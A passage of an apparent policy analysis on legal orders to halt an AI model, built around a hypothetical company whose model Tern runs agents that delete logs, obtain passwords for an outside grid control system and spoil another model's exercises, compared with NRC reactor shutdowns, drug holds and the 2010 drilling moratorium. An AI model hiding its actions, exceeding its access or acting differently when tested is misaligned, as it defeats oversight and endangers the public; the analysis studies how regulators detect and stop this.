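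Beaver Valley's owner shut down the reactor on 9 March, according to the NRC's *Order to Show Cause* for that plant. NRC staff spent the next three days at Stone & Webster's offices, and the firm confirmed that it had used the same version of the program for Surry. On 13 March Denton (1979), the NRC's director of reactor regulation, ordered Surry 1 into cold shutdown within 48 hours. He issued similar orders for Beaver Valley 1, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee and Surry 2, which was already shut down for repairs.

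The agency considered and rejected milder measures. Running at lower power would not have reduced the pressure or temperature in the pipes. Monitoring would not have helped because nobody could forecast earthquakes well enough, and extra staff would not have made the pipes stronger.

The NRC needed to show only that the plants might not meet their existing design requirements and that safety required a shutdown in the meantime, not that an earthquake was coming. Denton put the chance of an earthquake stronger than the plants were designed for at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year at each site. A danger that remote would probably not count as "imminent" under the July FRONTIER Act.

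The order looks expensive by the formula used earlier for Larkfield. *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions* (Kenneke, 1979) estimated that replacing Surry 1's electricity would cost about $340,000 a day, or $124 million a year. Even if such an earthquake had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and always caused an accident, the accident would have to cost more than $124 billion in 1979 prices to justify the shutdown. Weaker earthquakes, perhaps five times as likely, might also have broken badly designed pipes. Counting them lowers the figure to about $25 billion.

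Those estimates are very uncertain. The NRC warned that earthquake probabilities for a single site could vary more than tenfold depending on the assumptions. The agency's lawyers also concluded that it could not weigh broad economic costs against minimum safety standards, though it could reject additional measures that cost a lot for little benefit. With fixed standards like these, a regulator in an emergency does not have to estimate the odds of a disaster, but may have to close a plant at great expense over a small risk.

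The agency treated other reactors less strictly. About two dozen plants had used some form of the faulty addition, but the agency ordered only five to shut down. The owner of the two Brunswick reactors stopped them voluntarily, Salem 1 received an "immediate action letter", and many others kept running because the faulty method had affected only a few of their pipes. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also let some reactors of the same make run for several weeks while their owners made changes. It argued that a repeat of the accident would require several failures in sequence, whereas one earthquake could both break a cooling pipe and disable the emergency system. Using Tern to check the logs of Tern's own agents carries the same risk, because one flaw in Tern could affect both the agents and the check on them.

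### Checking the sums before restart

The Fort Myers News-Press article *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979) predicted that the ordered closures would last about a month, but Maine Yankee was off for ten weeks and Surry 1 for more than five months. It was easy to confirm that the plants had shut down, but checking whether their pipes were strong enough took more than 200 new computer runs, and engineers had to review each one.

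The NRC set up a separate review team for each plant. It also had to make sure the replacement software did not contain another mistake. Brookhaven National Laboratory independently solved standard piping problems, and the companies had to solve the same problems with their own programs. Brookhaven then repeated one real calculation from each plant, and NRC staff read parts of the programs' code. Before relying on Larkfield's evaluation software to clear Tern, an AI regulator could similarly test it on cases whose answers the regulator already knows.

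Maine Yankee needed only stiffer plates on two pipe supports, according to the NRC's *Termination of Order to Show Cause* of 24 May. Vepco, the owner of Surry, asked for an immediate restart on 5 June, when it had finished 29 of about 74 piping problems. Its *Report on the Reanalysis of Safety Related Piping Systems* (1979) called the small effects found so far "wholly incompatible" with the severity of the order and said the few changes Vepco expected to make had nothing to do with earthquake stress.

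The later results partly justified the NRC's decision to wait. Of the 63 problems in the final count, 19 required hardware changes, four of them because of earthquake stress. That is not many, and it doesn't prove that an earthquake would have caused an accident. But the rest of the analysis showed that Vepco's claim about the cause of the changes was wrong, which is a good reason to be wary when a company asks to restart based on early results.

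The NRC's *Order* of August 1979 let Surry 1 restart while most of the 518 pipe supports outside the containment building, which encloses the reactor, were still unchecked. Vepco had already dealt with the supports on the most important safety systems. It had 60 days to analyse the rest, and 24 hours to notify the NRC of any support with less than twice the strength it needed. It also had to shut the reactor after even a slight earthquake. Larkfield could similarly restart Tern in a sealed environment while tests continued, with a written list of events that would require stopping it again.

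The process may also have encouraged the companies to avoid repairs. Kenneke noted that when a pipe failed the new calculation, the companies preferred more elaborate analysis to new hardware, apparently because they feared that a design change would require a hearing before restart. Larkfield would probably argue about Tern's test results rather than retrain it if retraining meant a longer review.

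### Peach Bottom and the sleeping operators

The NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 because operators were sleeping in the control room, though nobody had found a fault in the machinery. The agency received a report of the sleeping on 24 March, and investigators confirmed it within days. On 31 March the NRC gave the Philadelphia Electric Company 36 hours to shut Unit 3. Unit 2 was already off for refuelling. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) describes operators sleeping or paying too little attention over at least five months, particularly on the night shift, and managers who knew about it or should have known.

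An NRC inspector had already seen an operator apparently asleep in June 1985, and a year later the agency criticised the staff's complacency about procedures. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, published in May 1989, reports that the company paid $485,000 in fines over Peach Bottom between 1970 and 1987. The shutdown cost it $58 million in the rest of 1987, which gave it a much stronger reason to change than the fines had.

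Before the company could propose a restart, it had to submit a plan for running the plant safely. Its first plan, in August 1987, was inadequate. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), it did not deal with the company's failure to find its own problems or show how the remedies would address the causes of those problems. The revised plan traced nine problems listed in the shutdown order to four root causes and gave specific actions for each cause. Larkfield's plan could take the same form, which would make it easier for the Secretary to spot a problem with no remedy.

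The company's chairman and president also retired, and the company removed the shift superintendents from licensed work. After retraining, the NRC interviewed each remaining operator individually to judge whether they had changed. It proposed a $1.25 million fine for the company and fined 33 present or former operators $500 to $1,000 each, the agency's first penalties against individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*.

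The agency accepted the plan in October 1988 but kept the plant shut while it checked whether the plan worked. Inspectors examined maintenance, emergency procedures and security, and assessed the plant's overall readiness. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that the commissioners voted 3 to 0 in April 1989 to let the plant restart, but it had to complete a technical checklist before reaching full power. The senior resident inspector then served on the NRC board that assessed the plant's performance during the restart.

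GAO found that the NRC had no criteria for what it or a company should do after a shutdown, so the company could not know at the start what would be enough to restart. Some vagueness is hard to avoid when the fault lies in people's habits, since no measurement shows that operators have become attentive. But the NRC could at least have said which inspections it would carry out and who would judge the results.

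A similar shutdown might be necessary if Larkfield's managers had known for months that agents were deleting logs and had done nothing, because retesting Tern would not fix a management failure. But Larkfield would have replaced Tern long before two years had passed, so an order aimed at how the company is run would have to cover whichever model it uses next.

### Davis-Besse and the extra 47 days

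In 2001 several reactors had cracks in their nozzles, the tubes through which control-rod machinery passes into the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC warned plants of the danger in a bulletin on 3 August. By November it had drafted an immediately effective order against the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Travers told the commissioners in *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01* that the order would require the owner, FirstEnergy, to stop producing power by 31 December and then give reasonable assurance that the nozzles had no significant defects.

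FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a refuelling stop at the end of March 2002 to shut down the reactor. The agency shelved the order and accepted 16 February as the shutdown date, according to a critical account published by NIRS, an anti-nuclear group. In March the company reported what NRC (2002) called "a large cavity" in the reactor's lid. Leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the high-pressure water. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called the damage the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

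The NRC's inspector general criticised the decision to allow the delay. Meserve (2003) replied for the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* that one of the five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The commissioners had a point, because the staff were worried about cracks and did not know about the cavity. The corrosion had also been developing for years, so the extra 47 days were a small part of the time the plant was in danger.

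The decision was still a poor one. Staff could examine the nozzles properly only with the reactor off, so by letting it run the agency also delayed the inspection that would settle the question. The Secretary could face the same difficulty if Larkfield argues that nobody has proved Tern's agents are still dangerous, because testing whether they are requires halting them. A short halt can be justified solely by the information the test would provide.

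Davis-Besse had a resident inspector, but that did not prevent the damage to the reactor lid. Rust and boric acid were visible on the lid during refuelling in 2000, and the inspector had been told. After the damage was discovered, the NRC issued a confirmatory action letter requiring its approval before restart. The company replaced the lid and had to show that its managers would no longer put production ahead of safety. The plant did not restart until March 2004.

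### What an AI regulator would have to build first

The NRC could act within days in 1979 because each plant already had a licence and a file describing what its safety systems were supposed to withstand. Larkfield began using Tern without asking anyone's permission, so in an emergency the Secretary would first have to establish that the law covered Tern and then find out how Larkfield used it. Licensing every internal model would be slow, but a shutdown plan filed in advance, like a bank's living will, would give an inspector much of what they need on the first day.

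Finding qualified inspectors could take longer than writing the law. The NRC's *Minutes* (1989) record that a new inspector needed about 18 months to qualify fully, and that the special panels overseeing restarts at troubled plants were effective but took a lot of staff time. At that rate, an AI regulator that hired its first inspectors in January 2027 would have qualified ones in mid-2028. They would also have to keep up with systems that change much faster than reactors do.

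Operating limits are harder still, because nobody can calculate how likely Tern is to attack a power grid the way engineers can calculate the stress on a pipe and compare it with a published standard. But some useful limits don't require that calculation. A company could agree in advance to stop any agent whose actions it cannot log, or any agent that obtains a password for an outside control system. Larkfield's agents would have broken both rules before the evaluator found them, so nobody would have needed to argue about whether a catastrophe was imminent.

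A reactor is also easy to find and impossible to copy, and restarting one takes many people hours of work. Larkfield could restart Tern in minutes, on servers that look the same from outside whether or not they are running it. The Secretary therefore can't rely on noticing a restart, which is another reason to divide the key to the weights between Larkfield and the regulator.

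## Appeals, expiry and permission to restart

If the regulator holds half the key to Tern's weights, Larkfield can't restart Tern without the regulator's help, even if the order was a mistake. Larkfield therefore needs a way to challenge the order, and legislators have to decide whether Tern stays off in the meantime. If a challenge suspends the order, Tern's agents will run again before anyone has decided whether they are dangerous. But if the order stays in force, a company that did nothing wrong may lose weeks of work before anyone outside the agency looks at the evidence.

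Both July bills keep the order in force while the company challenges it, as do the rules for reactors, drugs and banks. The company can ask for a stay, which would suspend the order until the dispute ends. Keeping the order in force is a sensible default, because if a petition alone suspended it, companies would file one immediately.

But it makes slow review expensive. Suppose halting Tern costs $20 million a day and, if the danger is real, each day of running Tern carries a 5 per cent chance of a $1 billion blackout. The expected harm if the danger is real is $50 million a day, so keeping Tern off during the dispute is worthwhile if the danger is more than 40 per cent likely to be real. A longer dispute doesn't change that threshold, because the cost of halting and the expected harm grow in proportion, but it does make a mistake more expensive. A wrongful halt costs $140 million if review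 takes a week and $700 million if it takes five.

### Two days to object

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours after an order to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider. The order stays in force during the review. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and the request is refused if no answer comes. This gives the company a decision within a week of the order, but it also lets the Secretary reject the company's arguments without giving a reason. Forty-eight hours is very little time to prepare those arguments, especially when the engineers who could best explain what Tern's agents did would still be searching for copies such as demo-7.

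The company has 60 days from the order to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The bill does not require it to ask the Secretary to reconsider first. If a party does ask an agency to reconsider a decision, that court generally treats the decision as not yet final for that party, so a company in a hurry may do better to go straight to court.

The bill doesn't set a standard for the court to apply or a deadline for its decision. Under general administrative law, the court would probably ask whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful. An appeals court normally works from the agency's written record, and the bill doesn't require the Secretary to hold a hearing or show the company the evidence before that record closes. The bill guarantees a hearing only before the Secretary imposes a fine.

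The order also has no expiry date. If Larkfield loses its appeal or misses the 60-day deadline, it could fix every fault in Tern and still be unable to restart the model unless the Secretary agrees.

### Forty-five days, then ninety

Section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act puts more of the time pressure on the government. The company has ten days from receiving a provisional order to apply for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days from the application to hold the hearing and decide. These periods may change. Targeted News Service reports that Lori Trahan released a summary of her revised version on 19 November, with the full text still to come.

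Under the bill's text, a provisional order expires after 45 days or seven days after the Secretary's decision on the hearing, whichever comes first. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes the order as expiring after 45 days. If Larkfield applies on day 1, the decision is due by day 31 and the order lapses by day 38. If Larkfield waits until day 10, the order can last the full 45 days.

The Secretary can replace a provisional order with a final one only while the provisional order is in force and after deciding any application for a hearing. If the Secretary never decides, the provisional order lapses on day 45 and no final order can follow. A second provisional order against similar activity must rest on "materially different" facts. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a failure to decide keeps the company shut down.

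At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it for its own immediate orders to mean enough trustworthy information for a reasonably cautious person to believe the charges. That is a lower standard than showing that the charges are more likely true than not. It is reasonable for a few weeks, but the Secretary also chooses the hearing officer, so Larkfield would argue its case before an official of the department that shut Tern down.

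A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new written finding based on current facts. The Secretary must publish final orders and renewals, with redactions if necessary, but does not have to publish provisional orders, so the public might not learn of a halt for up to 45 days. Congressional committees would receive a copy within three days.

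Until there is a final order, courts can hear only claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. After that, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. Courts normally grant a stay to a challenger who is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The FRONTIER Act, however, lets the court stay a final order "only if" it determines that the order is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Read literally, this wording would require Larkfield to win its case before it could get temporary relief.

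### The deadlines side by side

| Order | When it takes effect | First chance to be heard | Who must prove what | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Apparently at once; the bill names no moment | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours | Not stated | Never |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional | On service | Beforehand, unless the danger is too close; otherwise a hearing, if the company applies within ten days | Secretary: adequate evidence | After 45 days at most |
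| FRONTIER Act, final | On service | District court | Company: the order is arbitrary or unlawful | After 90 days, unless renewed |
| Immediate nuclear order | At once | Hearing request, normally within 20 days; the plant can challenge the immediate effect sooner | NRC staff: adequate evidence for acting immediately | No fixed date |
| Clinical hold | At once, by telephone or in writing | Discussion beforehand, unless patients face immediate and serious risk | Sponsor: it has dealt with each problem; the FDA answers within 30 days | No fixed date |
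| Imminent-hazard suspension | At once or on a timetable | Expedited hearing afterwards | Secretary: imminent hazard; in withdrawal proceedings, the company must prove the drug safe | No fixed date |
| Temporary bank order | On service | Court, if the bank applies within ten days | Regulator: its charges, at a later hearing | When the proceedings end |

Of these, only the FRONTIER Act sets a fixed expiry date for a halt. Drug and nuclear regulators can leave a halt in place indefinitely because the company needed permission to operate. Larkfield never needed permission to use Tern, so it is fairer to make the government justify the halt again every few months.

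### An order on a Monday morning

Suppose the government serves an order on Larkfield at 9 a.m. on a Monday. Larkfield files each challenge as soon as it can, and officials take nearly all the time they are allowed. The last column shows a bank contesting a temporary order served at the same time.

| Day | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Bank rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Monday | Order binds Larkfield | Provisional order binds Larkfield | Temporary order binds the bank |
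| 1, Tuesday | Larkfield asks the Secretary to reconsider | Larkfield applies for a hearing, and separately for the order to be lifted | Bank asks a district court to block the order |
| 6, Sunday | Silence becomes a refusal | | |
| 7, Monday | Larkfield petitions the D.C. Circuit and asks for a stay | | |
| 15, Tuesday | | Secretary refuses to lift the order | |
| 31, Thursday | | Secretary upholds the order after the hearing | Regulator's own hearing takes place between days 30 and 60 |
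| 37, Wednesday | | Secretary issues a final order | |
| 38, Thursday | | Larkfield sues in the district court | |
| 48, Sunday | | Last day for the court to set a schedule | |
| 127, Tuesday | Order continues unless the court or the Secretary has ended it | Final order lapses unless renewed | Order continues if the proceedings do |

The bank can reach a judge on the second day, and Larkfield can do so after a week under the AI Kill Switch Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, Larkfield must wait more than five weeks if it asks for a hearing. It might reach court sooner without one, because the Secretary could then issue a final order as early as day 11. But the Secretary would not have to act that soon, and Larkfield would have given up its best chance to see the evidence.

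The wait is probably constitutional. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a law that could make a suspended bank official wait 90 days for a decision. However, a grand jury had already indicted that official, so an independent body had looked at the evidence. The case against Tern may have had no independent review unless Larkfield's licensed evaluator referred it.

The bank rule is the best of the three for a company facing a mistaken order, but a judge with a few days and little technical knowledge might let a dangerous model restart. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the district court hear a request for a stay within the first ten days but requiring it to hear from an independent technical expert before granting one.

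### Hornbeck v. Salazar

The deepwater drilling moratorium of 2010 is an example of a halt that a judge blocked. On 20 April an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started a large oil spill. On 28 May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, banned new deepwater drilling for six months and suspended work on 33 wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose boats supplied the rigs, sued on 7 June. Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on 22 June, 25 days after it began.

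Feldman found that Hornbeck would probably win because Salazar had not explained why one rig's failure showed that all the others were dangerous, or why the moratorium applied to water deeper than 500 feet. The report behind the moratorium also gave the impression that outside engineers had endorsed it, although several had publicly objected. Feldman did not have to decide whether deepwater drilling was safe.

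Salazar said the same day that he would issue a new order. On 12 July he withdrew the first moratorium and imposed another, with a longer explanation and more evidence. The new one defined the affected rigs by their equipment instead of water depth, but it covered most of the same rigs. The appeals court then dismissed the government's appeal because the first moratorium no longer existed, so it never ruled on whether that moratorium was lawful. Feldman held the department in contempt for reimposing the ban. The appeals court reversed the contempt finding in 2012 because his earlier ruling had not forbidden a new order.

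This was a reasonable result for drilling. The judge made Salazar justify the ban properly, and few companies would have restarted a rig in the 20 days between the ruling and the new order, knowing that another ban was coming. But Larkfield could restart Tern in minutes, and in 20 days 10,000 agents could finish 1.2 million four-hour tasks. If a judge finds that an order against Tern is badly explained but the danger is plausible, the judge should therefore give the Secretary a few days to correct the order before the ruling takes effect.

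The FRONTIER Act might prevent the Secretary from doing what Salazar did. Once a court had set aside the final order, the Secretary would need a new provisional order before issuing another final one, and the new provisional order would require materially different facts. A better explanation of the same facts might not be enough. The rule is meant to stop a Secretary from keeping a company shut with one weak order after another, which is a real danger. But it should have an exception for an order that a court set aside only because of its reasoning or procedure.

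### Evidence the company may not see

At a hearing under section 8, the Secretary must give the company "all information on which the Secretary relied". The bill lets the Secretary send Congress a classified annex and redact the public version, but the hearing clause has no exception for secret information. If a spy had reported that a foreign government was using stolen access to Tern, the Secretary would apparently have to show Larkfield the report or justify the order without it.

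That is generous to the company, and intelligence agencies would probably object. The D.C. Circuit took a narrower view of what fairness requires in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), after the President ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. It held that Ralls had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act gives an AI company no explicit right to see or answer either kind, although the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order.

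Larkfield could not correct a mistake in evidence it never saw. For example, an intelligence report might confuse Tern with Osprey, an error Larkfield's engineers could spot in minutes if they saw the report. Congress could require an unclassified summary and let a Larkfield lawyer with a security clearance read the rest. The lawyer could not discuss the details with Larkfield's engineers, so at least one engineer should have a clearance too. Much of the evidence about internal use will come from Larkfield's own logs, so the government would have little reason to withhold it from the company.

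### Who pays for a mistaken halt

Any power to stop something can cause harm when used wrongly. Perez notes that pressing an escalator's stop button unnecessarily can injure riders, and lists responsibility for wrongful stops among the questions that AI laws have not settled. Neither July bill would compensate a company for a mistaken order.

Existing law would seldom fill that gap. In 1989 the FDA halted imports of Chilean fruit after finding traces of cyanide in two grapes. Growers and importers sued, alleging that the agency's laboratory had been careless. A federal appeals court held in *Fisher Bros. v. United States* (1995) that the government was immune because officials had used their judgement on a matter of policy. The Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property, and in *Yancey v. United States* (1990) turkey farmers won compensation after a quarantine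 forced them to sell a healthy breeding flock for meat. But the Supreme Court held in 2002 that even a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, so a claim for compensation over a 90-day halt to Tern would probably be weak.

Compensating companies for mistaken halts would make officials more careful, and companies might report problems more readily if a false alarm could not ruin them. But it could also make officials too reluctant to order a halt. At $20 million a day, a mistaken 37-day halt would cost the department $740 million, and a Secretary facing that bill might wait too long for proof. A limited scheme seems better. The government could pay wages and unavoidable server costs, up to a cap, if a court finds that officials lacked adequate evidence when they ordered the halt. It should pay nothing if their fear was reasonable but turned out to be wrong.

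Compensation awarded later would not save a company that runs out of cash during the halt. Suppose a start-up depends on a single model and has enough cash for 60 days. Under the FRONTIER Act timetable, it could not sue until day 38, when it would have about three weeks of cash left. It could comply fully with the order and still fail before the court rules. It would therefore be tempted to accept conditions it thought unnecessary, as Sarepta gave way to the FDA over Elevidys. If it accepted them, no court would review the order.

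The FRONTIER Act provides a quicker remedy than a lawsuit. The company can apply to have part of the order lifted, and the Secretary must decide within 14 days. The start-up could, for instance, offer to run its model without outside network access. But it should time its application carefully, because the Secretary can summarily refuse a second one that contains no important new facts.

### Who must show that it is safe to restart

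A halted drug trial can resume only when the FDA tells the sponsor it may. The sponsor has to respond to every problem the FDA raised, and the trial stays on hold if the FDA is late with its reply. Under the FRONTIER Act, Larkfield could restart Tern as soon as the order lapsed, even if nobody had fixed anything. The Secretary must also lift all or part of the order early if the company meets the order's conditions or if restarting would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill does not specify who must prove this. In practice Larkfield would have to, because it has the weights, the logs and the engineers.

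To renew an order, the Secretary must make a new finding that use of the model "presents" an imminent catastrophic risk on the facts at that time. Larkfield could argue that Tern presents no such risk because nobody is using it. The government would answer that renewing an order should follow the same test as lifting one, which depends on what would happen if the order ended. The government's reading makes much more sense, since otherwise no successful halt could be renewed. Congress could remove the doubt by using the same conditional wording in both clauses.

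Conditions set on the first day will not always fit what investigators find later. If Larkfield meets them all but the evaluator discovers that Tern has also been spoiling Plover's exercises, the Secretary must still lift the original order. The new facts might support another provisional order, but only if they amount to an imminent catastrophic risk. Larkfield also can't meet every condition by itself. The order requires the power company to change its passwords, so Tern could stay off for weeks if the utility is slow. The Secretary should be ready to accept a substitute, such as disconnecting the control system from outside networks.

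The SAFE AI Act may also have a gap, because its emergency halting orders would be exempt from the 18-month delay that Hashim and colleagues report for most of its measures. If the government's safety standards are among the delayed measures, the Secretary could halt a model more than a year before any standard for restarting it was published. Unless the order set its own standard, the company could face the kind of uncertainty that prolonged the shutdown at Peach Bottom.

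Permission to restart is also little use if officials don't act on it. Salazar lifted the second drilling moratorium on 12 October 2010, seven weeks early, but his department did not approve a new well of the kind it had banned until the end of February 2011. Earlier that month, Feldman had ordered the department to decide five pending applications within 30 days. An order against Tern should therefore require the government to release its half of the key within a day of the order ending.

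### Returning in stages

Larkfield should put its 10,000 agents back to work in stages. Perez observes that the return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, completed on 1 July, was staged and conditional on evidence, and that current rules on stopping AI barely cover this kind of return. The FRONTIER Act would allow it, since the Secretary could lift an order in part and permit use only with specified safeguards.

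Suppose Larkfield first runs Tern for a day on 30,000 tasks in a sealed environment, and no agent looks for passwords or deletes a log entry. If the tasks are independent and the monitor catches every recurrence, Larkfield can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 10,000. (With no failures in *n* trials, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.) But 10,000 agents finish about 60,000 tasks a day, so a rate just under that limit would produce nearly six incidents daily.

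A second stage could put 500 agents on real internal work without outside network access. They would finish 3,000 tasks a day, so another 30,000 would take ten days. This stage matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. To show that the full fleet would cause less than one incident a month, Larkfield would need 5.4 million clean tasks, which would take 90 days with all the agents running. No trial of practical length before full operation could include that many. The Secretary should therefore restore outside network access last, and only for agents whose work needs it.

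Monitoring Tern after the order ends needs a separate legal basis, because the Secretary must lift what remains of the order, including any requirement to keep complete logs, once Tern no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Larkfield's licensed evaluator could continue monitoring, but the July bill requires an evaluator only for the very largest developers. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, who could monitor a restarted model at a smaller company.

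The Secretary could also offer to let Larkfield restart Tern earlier if it signs a written agreement. Larkfield might promise to keep full logs for six months, let the evaluator test Tern again after each substantial change, and cut off all agents if one obtains an outside password. The agreement should state the penalty for breaking it, because the order that carried the fines and prison terms would have ended by then.
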